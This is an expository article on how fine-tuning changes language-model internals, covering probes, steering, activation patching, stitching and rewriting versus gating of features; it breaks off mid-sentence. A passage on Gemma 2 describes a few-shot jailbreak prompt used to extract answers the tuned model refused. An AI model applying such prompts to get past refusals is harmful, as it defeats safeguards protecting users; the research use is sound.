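# Rewritten representations and altered readouts in fine-tuned networks

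## Features, readouts and the comparison of a network before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means further training a neural network that has already been trained on a large body of data. In language models, it turns a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, into a tuned model, which answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. The change in behaviour is easier to observe than the change inside the network, because two different internal changes can produce the same behaviour. Training may have altered the internal patterns that encode a piece of information, or it may have left those patterns alone and altered the later computation that turns them into an answer.

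Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, examined a case where the difference matters. They gave the base and tuned versions of Google's open 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 the prompt "The average IQ of [occupation] is:" for 939 occupations. The base model completed the sentence with a number, while the tuned model refused about 80% of the time. They also fed both models a harmless sentence, "This document describes [occupation]", and recorded the internal activations at its last word. They fitted a simple linear predictor, called a probe, to predict the base model's number from its activations, then applied the probe to the tuned model's activations without refitting it.

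To check the predictions, the researchers needed the numbers the tuned model withheld, which they obtained with a jailbreak, a prompt that circumvents refusals. Their prompt placed five invented occupations, such as "Lunar Botanists", with random answers before the real question. For many attributes, the transferred probe predicted the jailbroken answers about as well as a probe fitted on the tuned model itself, and the IQ of occupations was among the best cases. Transfer was uneven, notably poorer for political figures and fictional people, and the three models in the study were small. Quite often, the model's own answer could still be recovered even though the model would not give it. The experiment did not test whether these answers were true, and there is no reason to assume they are.

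Behaviour alone would not have revealed this. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) reports results for *Gemma 3*, a later model in the same family. On a short test of factual recall, the 27-billion-parameter base model scores 0.880 and its tuned version 0.59. The researchers also gave the tuned model the base model's style of prompt, to rule out an effect of format, and concluded that it had forgotten facts. They may be right, but the score would also fall if the model still held the facts and they no longer reached the output. Distinguishing between these explanations requires examining the network's internals.

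### Layers, positions and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers, for each token position. Several dozen layers update these vectors in sequence, each adding its output to the existing vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

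A layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions: through it, the vector at one position can take in material from earlier positions, though never from later ones. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each with its own learned rule for which positions to draw on and what to copy. The second block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, treats each position separately and passes its vector through a wide row of neurons, units that compute a weighted sum and apply a simple nonlinear function to it. In the notation of Shrivastava and Holtzman, who leave out the normalisation steps, layer $l$ computes

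$$\hat{r}^{\,l-1} = r^{\,l-1} + \text{Attention}(r^{\,l-1}), \qquad r^{\,l} = \hat{r}^{\,l-1} + \text{MLP}(\hat{r}^{\,l-1}).$$

The starting vector $r^0$ is the token's embedding, which the network looks up in a table. After the last layer $L$, the network multiplies the vector by an "unembedding" matrix $U$ and converts the result into probabilities for the next token, $\text{softmax}(U^{\top} r^{L})$.

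Since every block only adds its output to the stream, the final vector equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks. Layer 5's output is still in the sum at layer 30 unless a block in between has cancelled it. An analyst can therefore stop the computation at any layer, examine what the stream contains there, and study separately what the remaining layers do with it.

A vector's position in the prompt matters as much as its depth in the network. The model computes its answer from the vector at the last position. When a prompt presents a text and then asks a question about it, *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) points out that information about the text can reach the answer only through the positions after the text, including the last. So a fine-tuned model may process the text just as its base model did but process the words of the question differently.

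### Features as directions, and what comes after them

A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as the language of a passage or the truth of a statement. Early interpretability research looked for features in single neurons and sometimes found them. Often a feature is spread over many neurons, so researchers began to look for directions in the space of activations. If a stream has only two numbers and French text pushes it along the direction (0.6, 0.8), a state of (3, 4) has a French value of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A state of (4, −3) has a French value of 0, even though its first number is larger than that of the first state, because the value depends on both numbers and neither encodes the language on its own.

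Treating features as directions works well in practice, with some reservations. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) calls the successes of linear methods largely descriptive because they do not explain why deep nonlinear networks should arrange information this way, and it proposes an explanation based on the architecture. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add that a set of feature directions is not a unique decomposition of a network's activity. A direction is best treated as a hypothesis about how the network encodes something.

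To separate encoding from use, an analyst chooses a cut, meaning a layer and a set of positions. The activations at the cut are the representation, and all the computation after it is the readout. In the simplest case the readout is linear too and produces a score $s = v \cdot r$, where $v$ is a vector of weights. Write the state as $r = a\,u + r'$, with $u$ the feature's direction, $a$ its strength and $r'$ everything else. Then

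$$s = a\,(v \cdot u) + v \cdot r'.$$

Fine-tuning can change the score $s$ by rotating $u$, changing the size of $a$, or altering $v$, and it can make any of these changes in only some contexts. Someone who sees only $s$ cannot tell which of these changes occurred. Whether a change belongs to the representation or the readout also depends on where the network is cut. For example, a change in layer 12 belongs to the readout if the cut is at layer 8, but helps form the representation if the cut is at layer 20.

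The vocabulary comes from the study of human and animal judgment. The psychologist Egon Brunswik, developing an analogy of Fritz Heider's, described a judge as someone who views the world through a lens of cues. A forecaster, for example, has to infer tomorrow's weather from cues such as today's temperature. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model separates how strongly each cue is related to the thing judged (its ecological validity) from how heavily the judge relies on it (its utilization). In one classic application, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four Rorschach test factors, and their estimates had a median correlation of 0.47 with the patients' test scores. That correlation alone doesn't show whether the cues were poor or the clinicians weighted them badly. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and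 Hogarth, 2007) represents the thing judged and the judgment as two weighted sums of the same cues, so a mismatch between the weights lowers accuracy even when the cues are good.

In neuroscience, Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017) draw a closely related distinction in *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception* between sensory coding, the mapping from a stimulus to neural activity, and information readout, the mapping from neural activity to a choice. In their example, the timing of nerve impulses may carry information about a stimulus while the downstream circuit responds only to their rate. An experimenter can then decode the timing information, but the animal cannot use it. Laubrock places two lenses in series inside a language model, one from the text to the representation and one from the representation to the answer. A psychologist studying a human judge has to infer the second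 lens from behaviour, whereas every intermediate state in a network can be recorded and replaced.

### Fine-tuning and shared ancestry

Pretraining produces a base model by training a network to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Fine-tuning then takes one or more of the following forms.

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example dialogues, token by token, in the same way as pretraining but on selected data.
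- Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers of which people or another model have preferred one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common version, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the point of reference.
- Reinforcement learning (RL) lets the model produce its own answers, scores them with a reward, and makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward may come from a model of human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check of the result ("verifiable rewards").

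Developers usually run several of these in sequence, and a few release the network after every stage. OLMo 2 7B, for example, is available as a base model, after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of RL with verifiable rewards. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that the base model fails to recall information from the prompt in 194 of 400 cases, compared with 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RL. Such a series shows when a change happened but does not isolate the effect of any one training objective. The same paper follows the related OLMo 3 through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. Recall in a harder condition drops from 0.590 to 0.510, while the accuracy of a probe refitted along the way shows no significant trend. This resembles the Gemma 2 case, except that no refusal is involved, though the paper cautions that the lack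 of a significant trend does not prove that the encoded information did not change.

All these methods start from the base model's weights and adjust them. The tuned model has the same architecture, and before the first training step, neuron 700 of layer 15 is the same neuron in both networks, with the same incoming and outgoing weights. Fine-tuning causes any later differences in its activity.

Two networks trained from separate random starting points have no built-in correspondence between their neurons. Swapping two neurons within an MLP block, together with all their connections, does not change the function the network computes. The numbering of neurons is therefore arbitrary, and nothing in training pushes two unrelated networks towards the same numbering. The networks may implement similar algorithms, but an analyst must first find out which parts correspond.

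*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studies models' tendency to agree with an opinion the user has stated. It plots the effect of each attention head in the tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B against the effect of the same head in the base model. This comparison depends on the models' shared ancestry, because head 7 of layer 10 in one model has no counterpart in an unrelated model. The ten strongest early heads in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads before tuning. Choosing the ten by their strength after tuning exaggerates the gap somewhat, but the slope of 1.33 for early heads also suggests that their effects grew with tuning.

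*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) argues from its results on conflicts between stored knowledge and the prompt that interpretability tools calibrated on a base model should also work on its fine-tuned version, provided that components keep their roles. Being derived from the base model does not guarantee this, since Hu and colleagues cite evidence that an algorithm can remain much the same over training while the components that implement it change. Whether a given head has kept its role should therefore be tested in each case.

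### Probes, steering, patching and stitching

A probe tests what an analyst can recover from a representation. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, stores the activations at one layer and position, and fits a simple model that predicts a property of the input from them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to neuroscience, where researchers decode brain scans with linear pattern classifiers. For a numerical property, and with the stored activations as the rows of a matrix $A$ and the known values in a vector $y$, Shrivastava and Holtzman compute the probe's weights as

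$$\hat{w} = (A^{\top}A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^{\top}y,$$

which is ordinary linear regression with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. When the subject is fine-tuning, it matters where the probe comes from. A probe refitted on the tuned model tests whether the information is still decodable along any direction. A probe carried over from the base model tests whether it is still decodable along the old one. In neither case has the researcher shown that the network uses the information, because fitting a probe leaves the network's computation untouched.

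Steering is an intervention in which the researcher adds a multiple of a feature direction to the residual stream at a chosen layer, lets the remaining layers run, and measures how the output changes. Laubrock uses the difference between the average activations of two classes of text as the direction and adds it at the last position of the prompt. He also adds random directions for comparison, since almost any sufficiently large addition will change the output.

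Activation patching replaces a network's activations with others produced by the same network or a related one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt and overwrites a selected part of its activations with the saved ones. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the selected part carries information about the landmark. Setting the same activations to zero would be cruder, because it would also remove any information they carry about what the two prompts share, such as the language or the kind of sentence. To study fine-tuning, the researcher keeps the prompt fixed and takes the saved activations from the other network, so that the patch transfers a difference made by training.

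Model stitching joins the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another. Unrelated networks generally need a trained adapter to translate between their activation spaces. Laubrock omits the adapter because a base model and its fine-tuned version start from the same pretrained weights, and checks in several ways whether their activation spaces are compatible. One check is centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. Rotations don't affect this score, so it could be perfect for two networks whose axes do not line up. A second check, how well the stitched network still predicts ordinary text, would expose such a mismatch. Stitching without an adapter amounts to patching the entire residual stream at every position of one layer. It can show at what depth a change occurs, and patching at selected positions can then show which part of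 the prompt carries the change.

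## Four ways fine-tuning can change the use of a feature

Stitching and patching both divide a network in two at a chosen layer. In symbols, the network computes

$$\text{output} = g(h(x)),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $h(x)$ the representation at the cut and $g$ the readout. Let $h_0$ and $g_0$ belong to the base model and $h_1$ and $g_1$ to the tuned model. If the two models answer a prompt differently, then $h$ has changed, or $g$ has, or both have.

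As before, we split the representation into a feature's activation $a(x)$ along its direction $u$ and a remainder $r(x)$, so that $h(x) = a(x)\,u + r(x)$. Let $w$ be the weight the readout gives the feature, meaning the change in output when $a$ rises by one unit. For a linear readout, $w$ is a constant. For a readout made of many attention and MLP blocks, the weight varies with the prompt, so $w$ is an average over a set of prompts. Fine-tuning can alter these quantities in four ways.

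- Rewriting changes what $h$ encodes, or along which direction. The direction $u$ may turn, $a(x)$ may stop varying with the property (erasure), or $h$ may gain a feature that the base model lacked.
- Rescaling keeps $u$ and multiplies $a(x)$ by the same positive constant on every prompt.
- Reweighting leaves $u$ and $a(x)$ alone and changes the size or sign of $w$.
- Context-dependent suppression multiplies $a(x)$ or $w$ by a factor $m(c)$ that is close to 0 in some contexts $c$ and close to 1 in others.

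Rewriting and rescaling change $h$, and reweighting changes $g$. Context-dependent suppression can occur in either. One training run may well do several of these to different features.

### A worked example

In this example, the representation consists of two numbers. The feature's direction is (1, 0) and its activation is 3, so the state is (3, 0). The readout takes the dot product of the state and the weights (2, 0), then adds a bias of −1, which gives 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. A positive output means "yes" and a negative output means "no".

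| Change | State at the cut | Readout weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0) | (2, 0) | 5 |
| Rewriting: rotation by 30° | (2.6, 1.5) | (2, 0) | 4.2 |
| Rescaling: a tenth of the size | (0.3, 0) | (2, 0) | −0.4 |
| Reweighting: a tenth of the weight | (3, 0) | (0.2, 0) | −0.4 |
| Context-dependent suppression | (max(0, 3 − 4c), 0) | (2, 0) | 5 if c = 0, −1 if c = 1 |

The rotation moves part of the feature into the second number, which this readout ignores. For a rotation by an angle $\theta$, the output is $6\cos\theta - 1$, which turns negative only beyond about 80°. A 30° rotation is realistic, since *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35° between base models and their successors. Rotations of that size would leave the output in the example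 between 4.7 and 3.9, so a feature's direction can change considerably before the answer does.

Rescaling and reweighting both turn $2a - 1$ into $0.2a - 1$, so they give the same output for every activation, and testing the model on more prompts cannot distinguish them. More prompts can distinguish some other changes. Lowering the bias from −1 to −6.4 also gives −0.4 on this prompt, but on a prompt with an activation of 6 it gives 5.6, compared with 0.2 for rescaling or reweighting. Distinguishing rescaling from reweighting requires access to the network's internals. For example, feeding the base model's activation on the original prompt to the tuned readout gives 5 after rescaling and −0.4 after reweighting.

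The suppressed feature behaves differently from all of these. A tester who tries only prompts with c = 0 finds no change, and one who tries only c = 1 might conclude that training had erased the feature. When c = 1, the unit subtracts 4 from the activation and sets negative results to 0, so an activation of 8 still comes through as 4 and the output is 7. A multiplicative gate set to 0 would have blocked this larger activation too. Suppression that looks complete on ordinary prompts may therefore fail on prompts that activate the feature unusually strongly.

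### The two senses of gating

"Gating" can mean switching a signal on and off or scaling it. *Gated networks* (2015), an inventory of gated architectures, describes a neuron that stops or passes the signal between two other neurons. It also describes the more general case in which one neuron multiplies the signal between two others, so that a value of 0 blocks it. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) likewise treats a gate as open near 1 and closed near 0, and it counts attention in sensory systems, which multiplies a neuron's inputs by a gain, as a graded form of gating. In both accounts, a signal sets the multiplying factor while the network runs. Reweighting is therefore gating only loosely, because a weight that training has permanently lowered is not set by a signal in this way.

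"Gating" in the broad sense is a useful term for the changes that leave a feature's direction intact: rescaling, reweighting and context-dependent suppression. In the narrow sense, it means only context-dependent suppression. *GAIN* (2026), which adapts language models to new domains by multiplying their weights, gives the neuroscientific reason for grouping these changes. Multiplying a neuron's output by a factor doesn't change which stimuli it responds to, but adding to its output can.

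If training has reweighted a feature everywhere, its influence should be weak in all contexts, whereas a feature that has been gated in the narrow sense should still work at full strength in some. Anyone who claims that a feature is gated in this sense should be able to give an example of such a context.

A claim of gating therefore has to specify a feature, a cut and a set of contexts. For Gemma 2's refusals to state the average IQ of an occupation, the feature is the number the model would otherwise give, and the contexts are the plain question and the jailbreak prompt. The cut is less well established. Shrivastava and Holtzman's probe can decode the estimate after a harmless sentence about the occupation, but showing that the model computes the estimate and then suppresses it during a refusal would require a cut in the processing of the refused question.

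*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines its categories differently. It calls information erased when a linear probe can no longer recover it, rerouted when a probe can still recover it but the model's decisions no longer depend on it as before, and rescaled when it remains recoverable and in use but takes up a smaller share of the activations' variance. "Rescaled" thus implies that the readout has compensated for the smaller size. The shrunken activation in the example, with its readout unchanged, would count as rerouted in this scheme, because the output now depends on the feature only a tenth as much.

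Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, start from an approximate formula for the probability that a model shows some behaviour, such as agreeing with the user:

$$p \approx \sigma\big(\beta^{\top}[z(x) + \tau]\big), \qquad z(x) = U^{\top}\bar{\phi}(x).$$

Here $\bar{\phi}(x)$ is the standardised internal state, $U$ is a small set of directions relevant to the behaviour, $z(x)$ is the state's position along those directions, $\beta$ holds the readout weights, $\tau$ is a threshold, and $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. The paper calls a change in $U$ "rewriting" and a change in any of the rest "reweighting". Reweighting in this sense is therefore close to gating in the broad sense, but it also includes cases in which the model simply enters different states after training. As in the example, the formula is ambiguous, because moving every $z(x)$ by some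 amount has exactly the same effect on $p$ as moving $\tau$ by that amount.

### Why the function alone does not settle the matter

That rescaling and reweighting coincide is a special case of a general result, which Li and colleagues state as their Proposition 1. Let $G$ be any invertible matrix, meaning a linear transformation that another matrix, $G^{-1}$, undoes. Replace the representation $h$ by $Gh$, and replace the readout $g$ by $g \circ G^{-1}$, which first undoes $G$ and then applies $g$. For every prompt $x$,

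$$(g \circ G^{-1})(G\,h(x)) = g(G^{-1}G\,h(x)) = g(h(x)).$$

The new network has a different representation and a different readout, but it gives the same output on every possible prompt. In the example, if $G$ rotates the state by 30°, the state becomes (2.60, 1.5), the compensated weights become (1.73, 1), and the output is 4.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 5. If $G$ instead divides the state by 10, the state becomes (0.3, 0), the weights become (20, 0), and the output is again 5.

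The proposition also covers probes and interventions. If a probe $f$ predicts a property from $h$, then $f \circ G^{-1}$ makes the same predictions from $Gh$, so the best accuracy is the same in both networks as long as the researcher's family of probes contains both. If a researcher replaces the part of $h$ that lies in some subspace with the corresponding part from another prompt, the matching replacement in $Gh$ has the same effect on the output. However, the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations becomes $G\Sigma G^{\top}$, which can equal any covariance $\Sigma'$ of the same rank. If $\Sigma = LL^{\top}$ and $\Sigma' = L'L'^{\top}$, any $G$ for which $GL = L'$ produces $\Sigma'$. A feature's share of the variance therefore does not show how much information the network holds about it or how much the output depends on it. Li and colleagues confirmed this in a small trained network,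 where scaling a set of directions by 0.1 and compensating in the readout changed their share of the variance by a factor of 20 to 100 but left the probe and intervention results unchanged.

Ordinary least squares meets the condition on probes, but ridge regression, the penalised method whose formula appeared with the Gemma 2 probes, does not. A shrunken feature needs large probe weights, which the penalty discourages. In one calculation, Li and colleagues scaled a feature's activations by 0.03 and adjusted the readout to match. The share of variation explained stayed at 0.954 with a least-squares probe but fell to 0.139 with a ridge probe. A researcher using the ridge probe could have wrongly reported that training had erased the information.

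A network can also move gradually between such equivalent versions of itself as its weights change. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies a two-layer linear network whose weights drift at random among settings that compute the same function. The hidden representations change continuously while the output stays fixed, and the different versions of the network vary in how sensitive they are to noise. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) shows, however, that under certain technical assumptions, the final-layer representations of two models that behave identically can differ only by an invertible linear map and a constant shift.

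A feature's direction and size depend on the coordinates, but whether a linear probe can recover it and whether the output responds to it do not. Suppose training cuts the readout weight to exactly 0. The output is then −1 on every prompt, as it would be if training had erased the feature from the representation. A probe can tell these two networks apart, because only the first still contains the feature, and no invertible matrix turns one into the other, because multiplication by 0 can't be undone. A tenfold cut is reversible, so it can be described as a change in either the readout or the representation. *GAIN* uses the identity $h(SW) = (hS)W$, where $W$ is a weight matrix and $S$ scales individual coordinates, to describe the same operation as a change in the weights or in the activations entering them. Both descriptions give the same function, so the function alone can't be used to choose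 between them.

### What normalisation and common ancestry add

Normalisation limits the choice of $G$ in a transformer. Before each block reads the residual stream, a normalisation layer divides the vector by a measure of its length, so changing one coordinate also rescales the others. For example, the state (3, 4) has length 5 and is normalised to (0.6, 0.8). If training shrinks the first number tenfold, the state becomes (0.3, 4), which is normalised to roughly (0.075, 0.997). Multiplying the first readout weight by ten then gives an effective value of 0.75 instead of 0.6, and the second number has also changed. The error varies with the prompt, so no fixed adjustment of the weights removes it.

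This restriction does not apply to rotations, because they do not alter a vector's length. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models at low numerical precision, uses this property to rotate a model's activations without changing its output. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, work out exactly which transformations leave the output unchanged under RMSNorm, the form of normalisation in most current open models. Once an analyst has folded the layer's learned multipliers into the neighbouring weights, the stream can be rotated (or reflected) and scaled by a single overall factor. All layers must share the same rotation and scale factor because they write to the same stream.

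A rotation shared across layers preserves the angles between features, so it cannot explain why fine-tuning would turn one feature relative to the others. It also cannot explain a feature that turns at layer 20 but not at layer 5, or one that shrinks while the rest of the residual stream keeps its size.

The freedom is smaller still if the analyst leaves the learned multipliers in place. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that the stream's coordinates can then only be reordered or have their signs changed, provided that the multipliers differ enough from one coordinate to another. For LayerNorm, an older normalisation that also subtracts the mean, he finds that only reordering and a single overall change of sign remain. Permitted changes altered the output scores of seven architectures by at most 0.00013, whereas flipping signs independently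 in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, altered its scores by 105.8.

The blocks themselves are less constrained. Many current models have gated MLPs, in which one branch of the block multiplies another. Li and Shen show that scaling the value branch by any nonzero factors and dividing the output weights by the same factors leaves the block's output unchanged. The same holds inside an attention head for any invertible transformation of the value vectors, provided the output weights undo it. Rescaling and reweighting therefore remain interchangeable at these points. If a neuron in a gated MLP becomes ten times less active, we can't tell whether its effect has changed without checking its outgoing weights.

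Common ancestry removes much of the freedom in coordinates that normalisation leaves. A tuned model starts in its base model's coordinates, and the training loss does not push it towards a pure change of coordinates, which would leave the loss unchanged. Sweeney tested whether related models keep the same coordinates by finding, for each coordinate of one model's residual stream, the best match in another's. Between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its version with further training on mathematics, the best match was the same coordinate in 96.2% of cases, and between the base and instruction-tuned versions it was the same in all cases. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which descends from the mathematics model, matched its parent in every coordinate but matched the separately pretrained Qwen2-1.5B in only 0.2%.

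Separately trained networks may have much in common once they are aligned. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) finds that pretrained models can arrange inputs in similar ways while using different coordinates. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, studied nine copies of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, each trained from a different random start. A dictionary of features learned from one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant guess. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two copies, the dictionary worked almost as well as it did on the copy it was learned from. The fitted rotations looked randomly drawn.

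The behaviour of two networks also doesn't determine which of their coordinates correspond. Sweeney proves this by supposing that a rule could take the two networks' functions and return the correct matching between their coordinates. Reordering one network's coordinates and adjusting its weights accordingly leaves its function unchanged, so the rule must return the same matching as before, but the correct matching has changed. A starting point shared between the networks supplies the missing information.

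Even when two models share coordinates, they may use them differently. Sweeney moved small sets of weight changes, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, between the Qwen2.5 base and mathematics models without any realignment. Changes from the mathematics model raised the base model's accuracy from 0.549 to 0.844. Changes from the base model raised the mathematics model's accuracy only from 0.630 to 0.654, and none of the fitted alignments did better. These models have 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, so inherited coordinates are only a strong default assumption for larger models until someone has checked.

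Feature directions can also drift during training, even between related models. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that the safety direction in its distilled models rotated about as much as 38 control directions unrelated to safety. A 30° rotation is therefore a real difference between two related models, but showing that training affected one feature in particular requires a comparison with such controls.

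### The same change seen from different cuts

Even with the coordinates settled, the label still depends on the cut. Let $F_1, \dots, F_L$ be the layers. A cut after layer $\ell$ gives

$$h_\ell = F_\ell \circ \dots \circ F_1, \qquad g_\ell = F_L \circ \dots \circ F_{\ell+1}.$$

If fine-tuning changes layer 10 and nothing else, $g_5$ changes and $h_5$ does not, whereas $h_{15}$ changes and $g_{15}$ does not.

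In the worked example, the name for a change depends on the layer at which the analyst cuts the network. Suppose the state after layer 5 is (3, 0). Blocks can only add to the stream, so layer 10 shrinks the feature by writing (−2.7, 0), which leaves (0.3, 0). From layer 5 this is reweighting, because the network encodes the feature as before and the later layers reduce its effect. From layer 15 it is rescaling. If layer 10 writes (−0.4, 1.5) instead, the state becomes (2.6, 1.5), the rotated state in the table. An analyst at layer 15 sees rewriting, while one at layer 5 sees a modest reweighting, because the output depends on the original activation 87% as strongly as before. The boundary between rewriting and gating can therefore move with the cut.

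The claim that fine-tuning "changes the readout and leaves the representation alone" is definite only for a specified layer. At either end of the network, the distinction becomes trivial. Before the first layer, the representation consists of the token embeddings, so every difference between the models counts as a change of readout unless training has altered the embeddings. After the last layer, every difference counts as a change of representation unless training has altered the unembedding matrix.

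The choice of positions has a similar effect. Laubrock examined why fine-tuning made two models worse at judging whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. Stitching pointed to the weights of the early layers. From the middle of the network onward, though, swapping the states at positions after the text transferred the change between checkpoints, while swapping the states at the text positions did not. A mid-depth cut through only the text positions therefore places the change in the readout, but a cut at the same depth that includes the question positions places it in the representation.

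The labels are still not arbitrary, because an analyst can move the cut and record where the label switches. If training altered a single layer, the label switches at that layer. Ordinary fine-tuning alters many layers, so the switch is gradual, and more of the behavioural difference is already present in the representation as the cut moves deeper. The feature must also exist at the cut. Five layers into a deep network, the model may not yet have computed whether a statement is true, so finding the same activations there in both models would reveal little about how fine-tuning changed the representation of truth.

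## When fine-tuning rewrites a representation

Researchers have looked for rewritten representations in open language models by measuring rotation and searching for new features, but these measures can mislead. One method labeled thousands of features as new, though the base model already had most of them. Another can show near-perfect stability even after a large change. Erasure depends largely on the training objective, since weight decay, a penalty on large weights, may gradually remove what the new task does not need.

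### How far directions turn

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Marios Tsatsos measured how far fine-tuning rotated one direction and how well a probe trained on the base model still worked afterwards. He used four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two tuned versions of each. One was the developer's own chat model, and the other was a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek made by training the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with its larger model R1.

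Tsatsos gave every model the 450 prompts of XSTest, a benchmark that uses the same alarming words in harmless and harmful requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". In each model, the safety direction runs from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe ones. He also trained a probe on the base model's activations at one layer and applied it unchanged to the tuned models. He always tested the probe on types of prompt it had not been trained on, and scored it by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the base models, the probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931.

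| Base model | Tuned version | Rotation θ | Change in AUC | cos θ | Share of separation kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | distilled | 34.9° | −0.003 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | distilled | 35.1° | −0.011 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | distilled | 31.2° | +0.003 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | distilled | 30.5° | +0.010 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | chat | 33.6° | −0.006 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
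| Llama 3.1 8B | chat | 24.2° | +0.017 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | chat | 17.4° | +0.027 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | chat | 17.1° | +0.006 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC. The largest change, a gain, came with one of the two smallest rotations. On OR-Bench, which was not used in training, the AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053, although the probes were already weaker there on the base models (0.669 to 0.840).

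A rotation should reduce a fixed probe's accuracy by an amount that can be calculated. Suppose the tuned model's activations on safe and unsafe prompts form two Gaussian clouds, each with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and that their centres are $\delta\sigma$ apart. A probe aligned with the line between the centres separates the classes by $\delta$ standard deviations. A probe at an angle $\theta$ to that line picks up only the part of the gap along its own direction, $\delta\sigma\cos\theta$. The standard deviation along the probe is still $\sigma$, so the separation falls to $\delta\cos\theta$ standard deviations.

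To compare this with the data, Tsatsos converted AUC into separation. The difference between a random unsafe score and a random safe one has mean $\delta\sigma$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, so

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a probe trained on that model itself scored 0.881, which corresponds to a separation of about 1.67. A rotation of 34.9° should reduce what the old probe captures to 0.82 × 1.67 = 1.37, an AUC of about 0.83. The old probe scored 0.875.

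In all four distilled models, the old probe keeps between 6 and 16 percentage points more of the separation than the angle predicts. The evidence is weak, because the uncertainty interval excludes zero in only one of the four, and the difference has no consistent sign in the chat models. Tsatsos calls the result exploratory.

The excess may arise because real clouds are not round. Suppose training keeps the gap between the class centres at 3 along the old direction and adds a gap of 1.73 along a perpendicular one. The line between the centres turns by 30°, but the old probe still measures a gap of 3. If the spread is 1 in both directions, a new probe could use both gaps to reach a separation of 3.46, and the old probe keeps 87% of that, as predicted. If the spread along the new direction is 3, the new probe gains little from the added gap, and the old one keeps 98%. The classes were also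 slightly easier to separate in the tuned models than in the base models, which helps explain why some transferred probes scored higher than they had originally.

Tsatsos built 38 control directions the same way as the safety direction, but from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five came from the different ways of splitting the eight groups of prompts into halves. The other three were based on whether a prompt began with "How", contained a capitalised word after the first, or was longer than the median. In three of the four distilled models, the safety direction turned slightly further than all 35 split directions, and in the fourth it turned slightly less, with margins of only about 0.01 in cosine. The prompt-length direction turned further than the safety direction in all four.

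Fine-tuning does not always rotate a direction this far. In a preliminary run that is less fully documented, Tsatsos examined four models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone. Their safety directions had a cosine of at least 0.999 with the originals, a rotation of less than 3°.

The study didn't measure behaviour or run any interventions, so the probe's continued success doesn't show how the model's later layers responded to the change. Those layers were trained at the same time and may have adapted to the feature's new direction, or they may still respond to the old one. The safety direction also doesn't represent harm alone, since the base probes flagged between 29% and 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign.

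### New features and the artefacts of crosscoders

A probe tests for a property the researcher has already chosen, so it is of little use for finding features nobody expected. To find those, researchers use sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has a direction and an activation, which is zero on most inputs. Many latents correspond to recognisable concepts.

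A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for two models. Its encoder reads the base and chat models' activations on the same text and computes a single activation $f_j$ for each latent $j$. The latent has a separate direction in each model, so the reconstructions are

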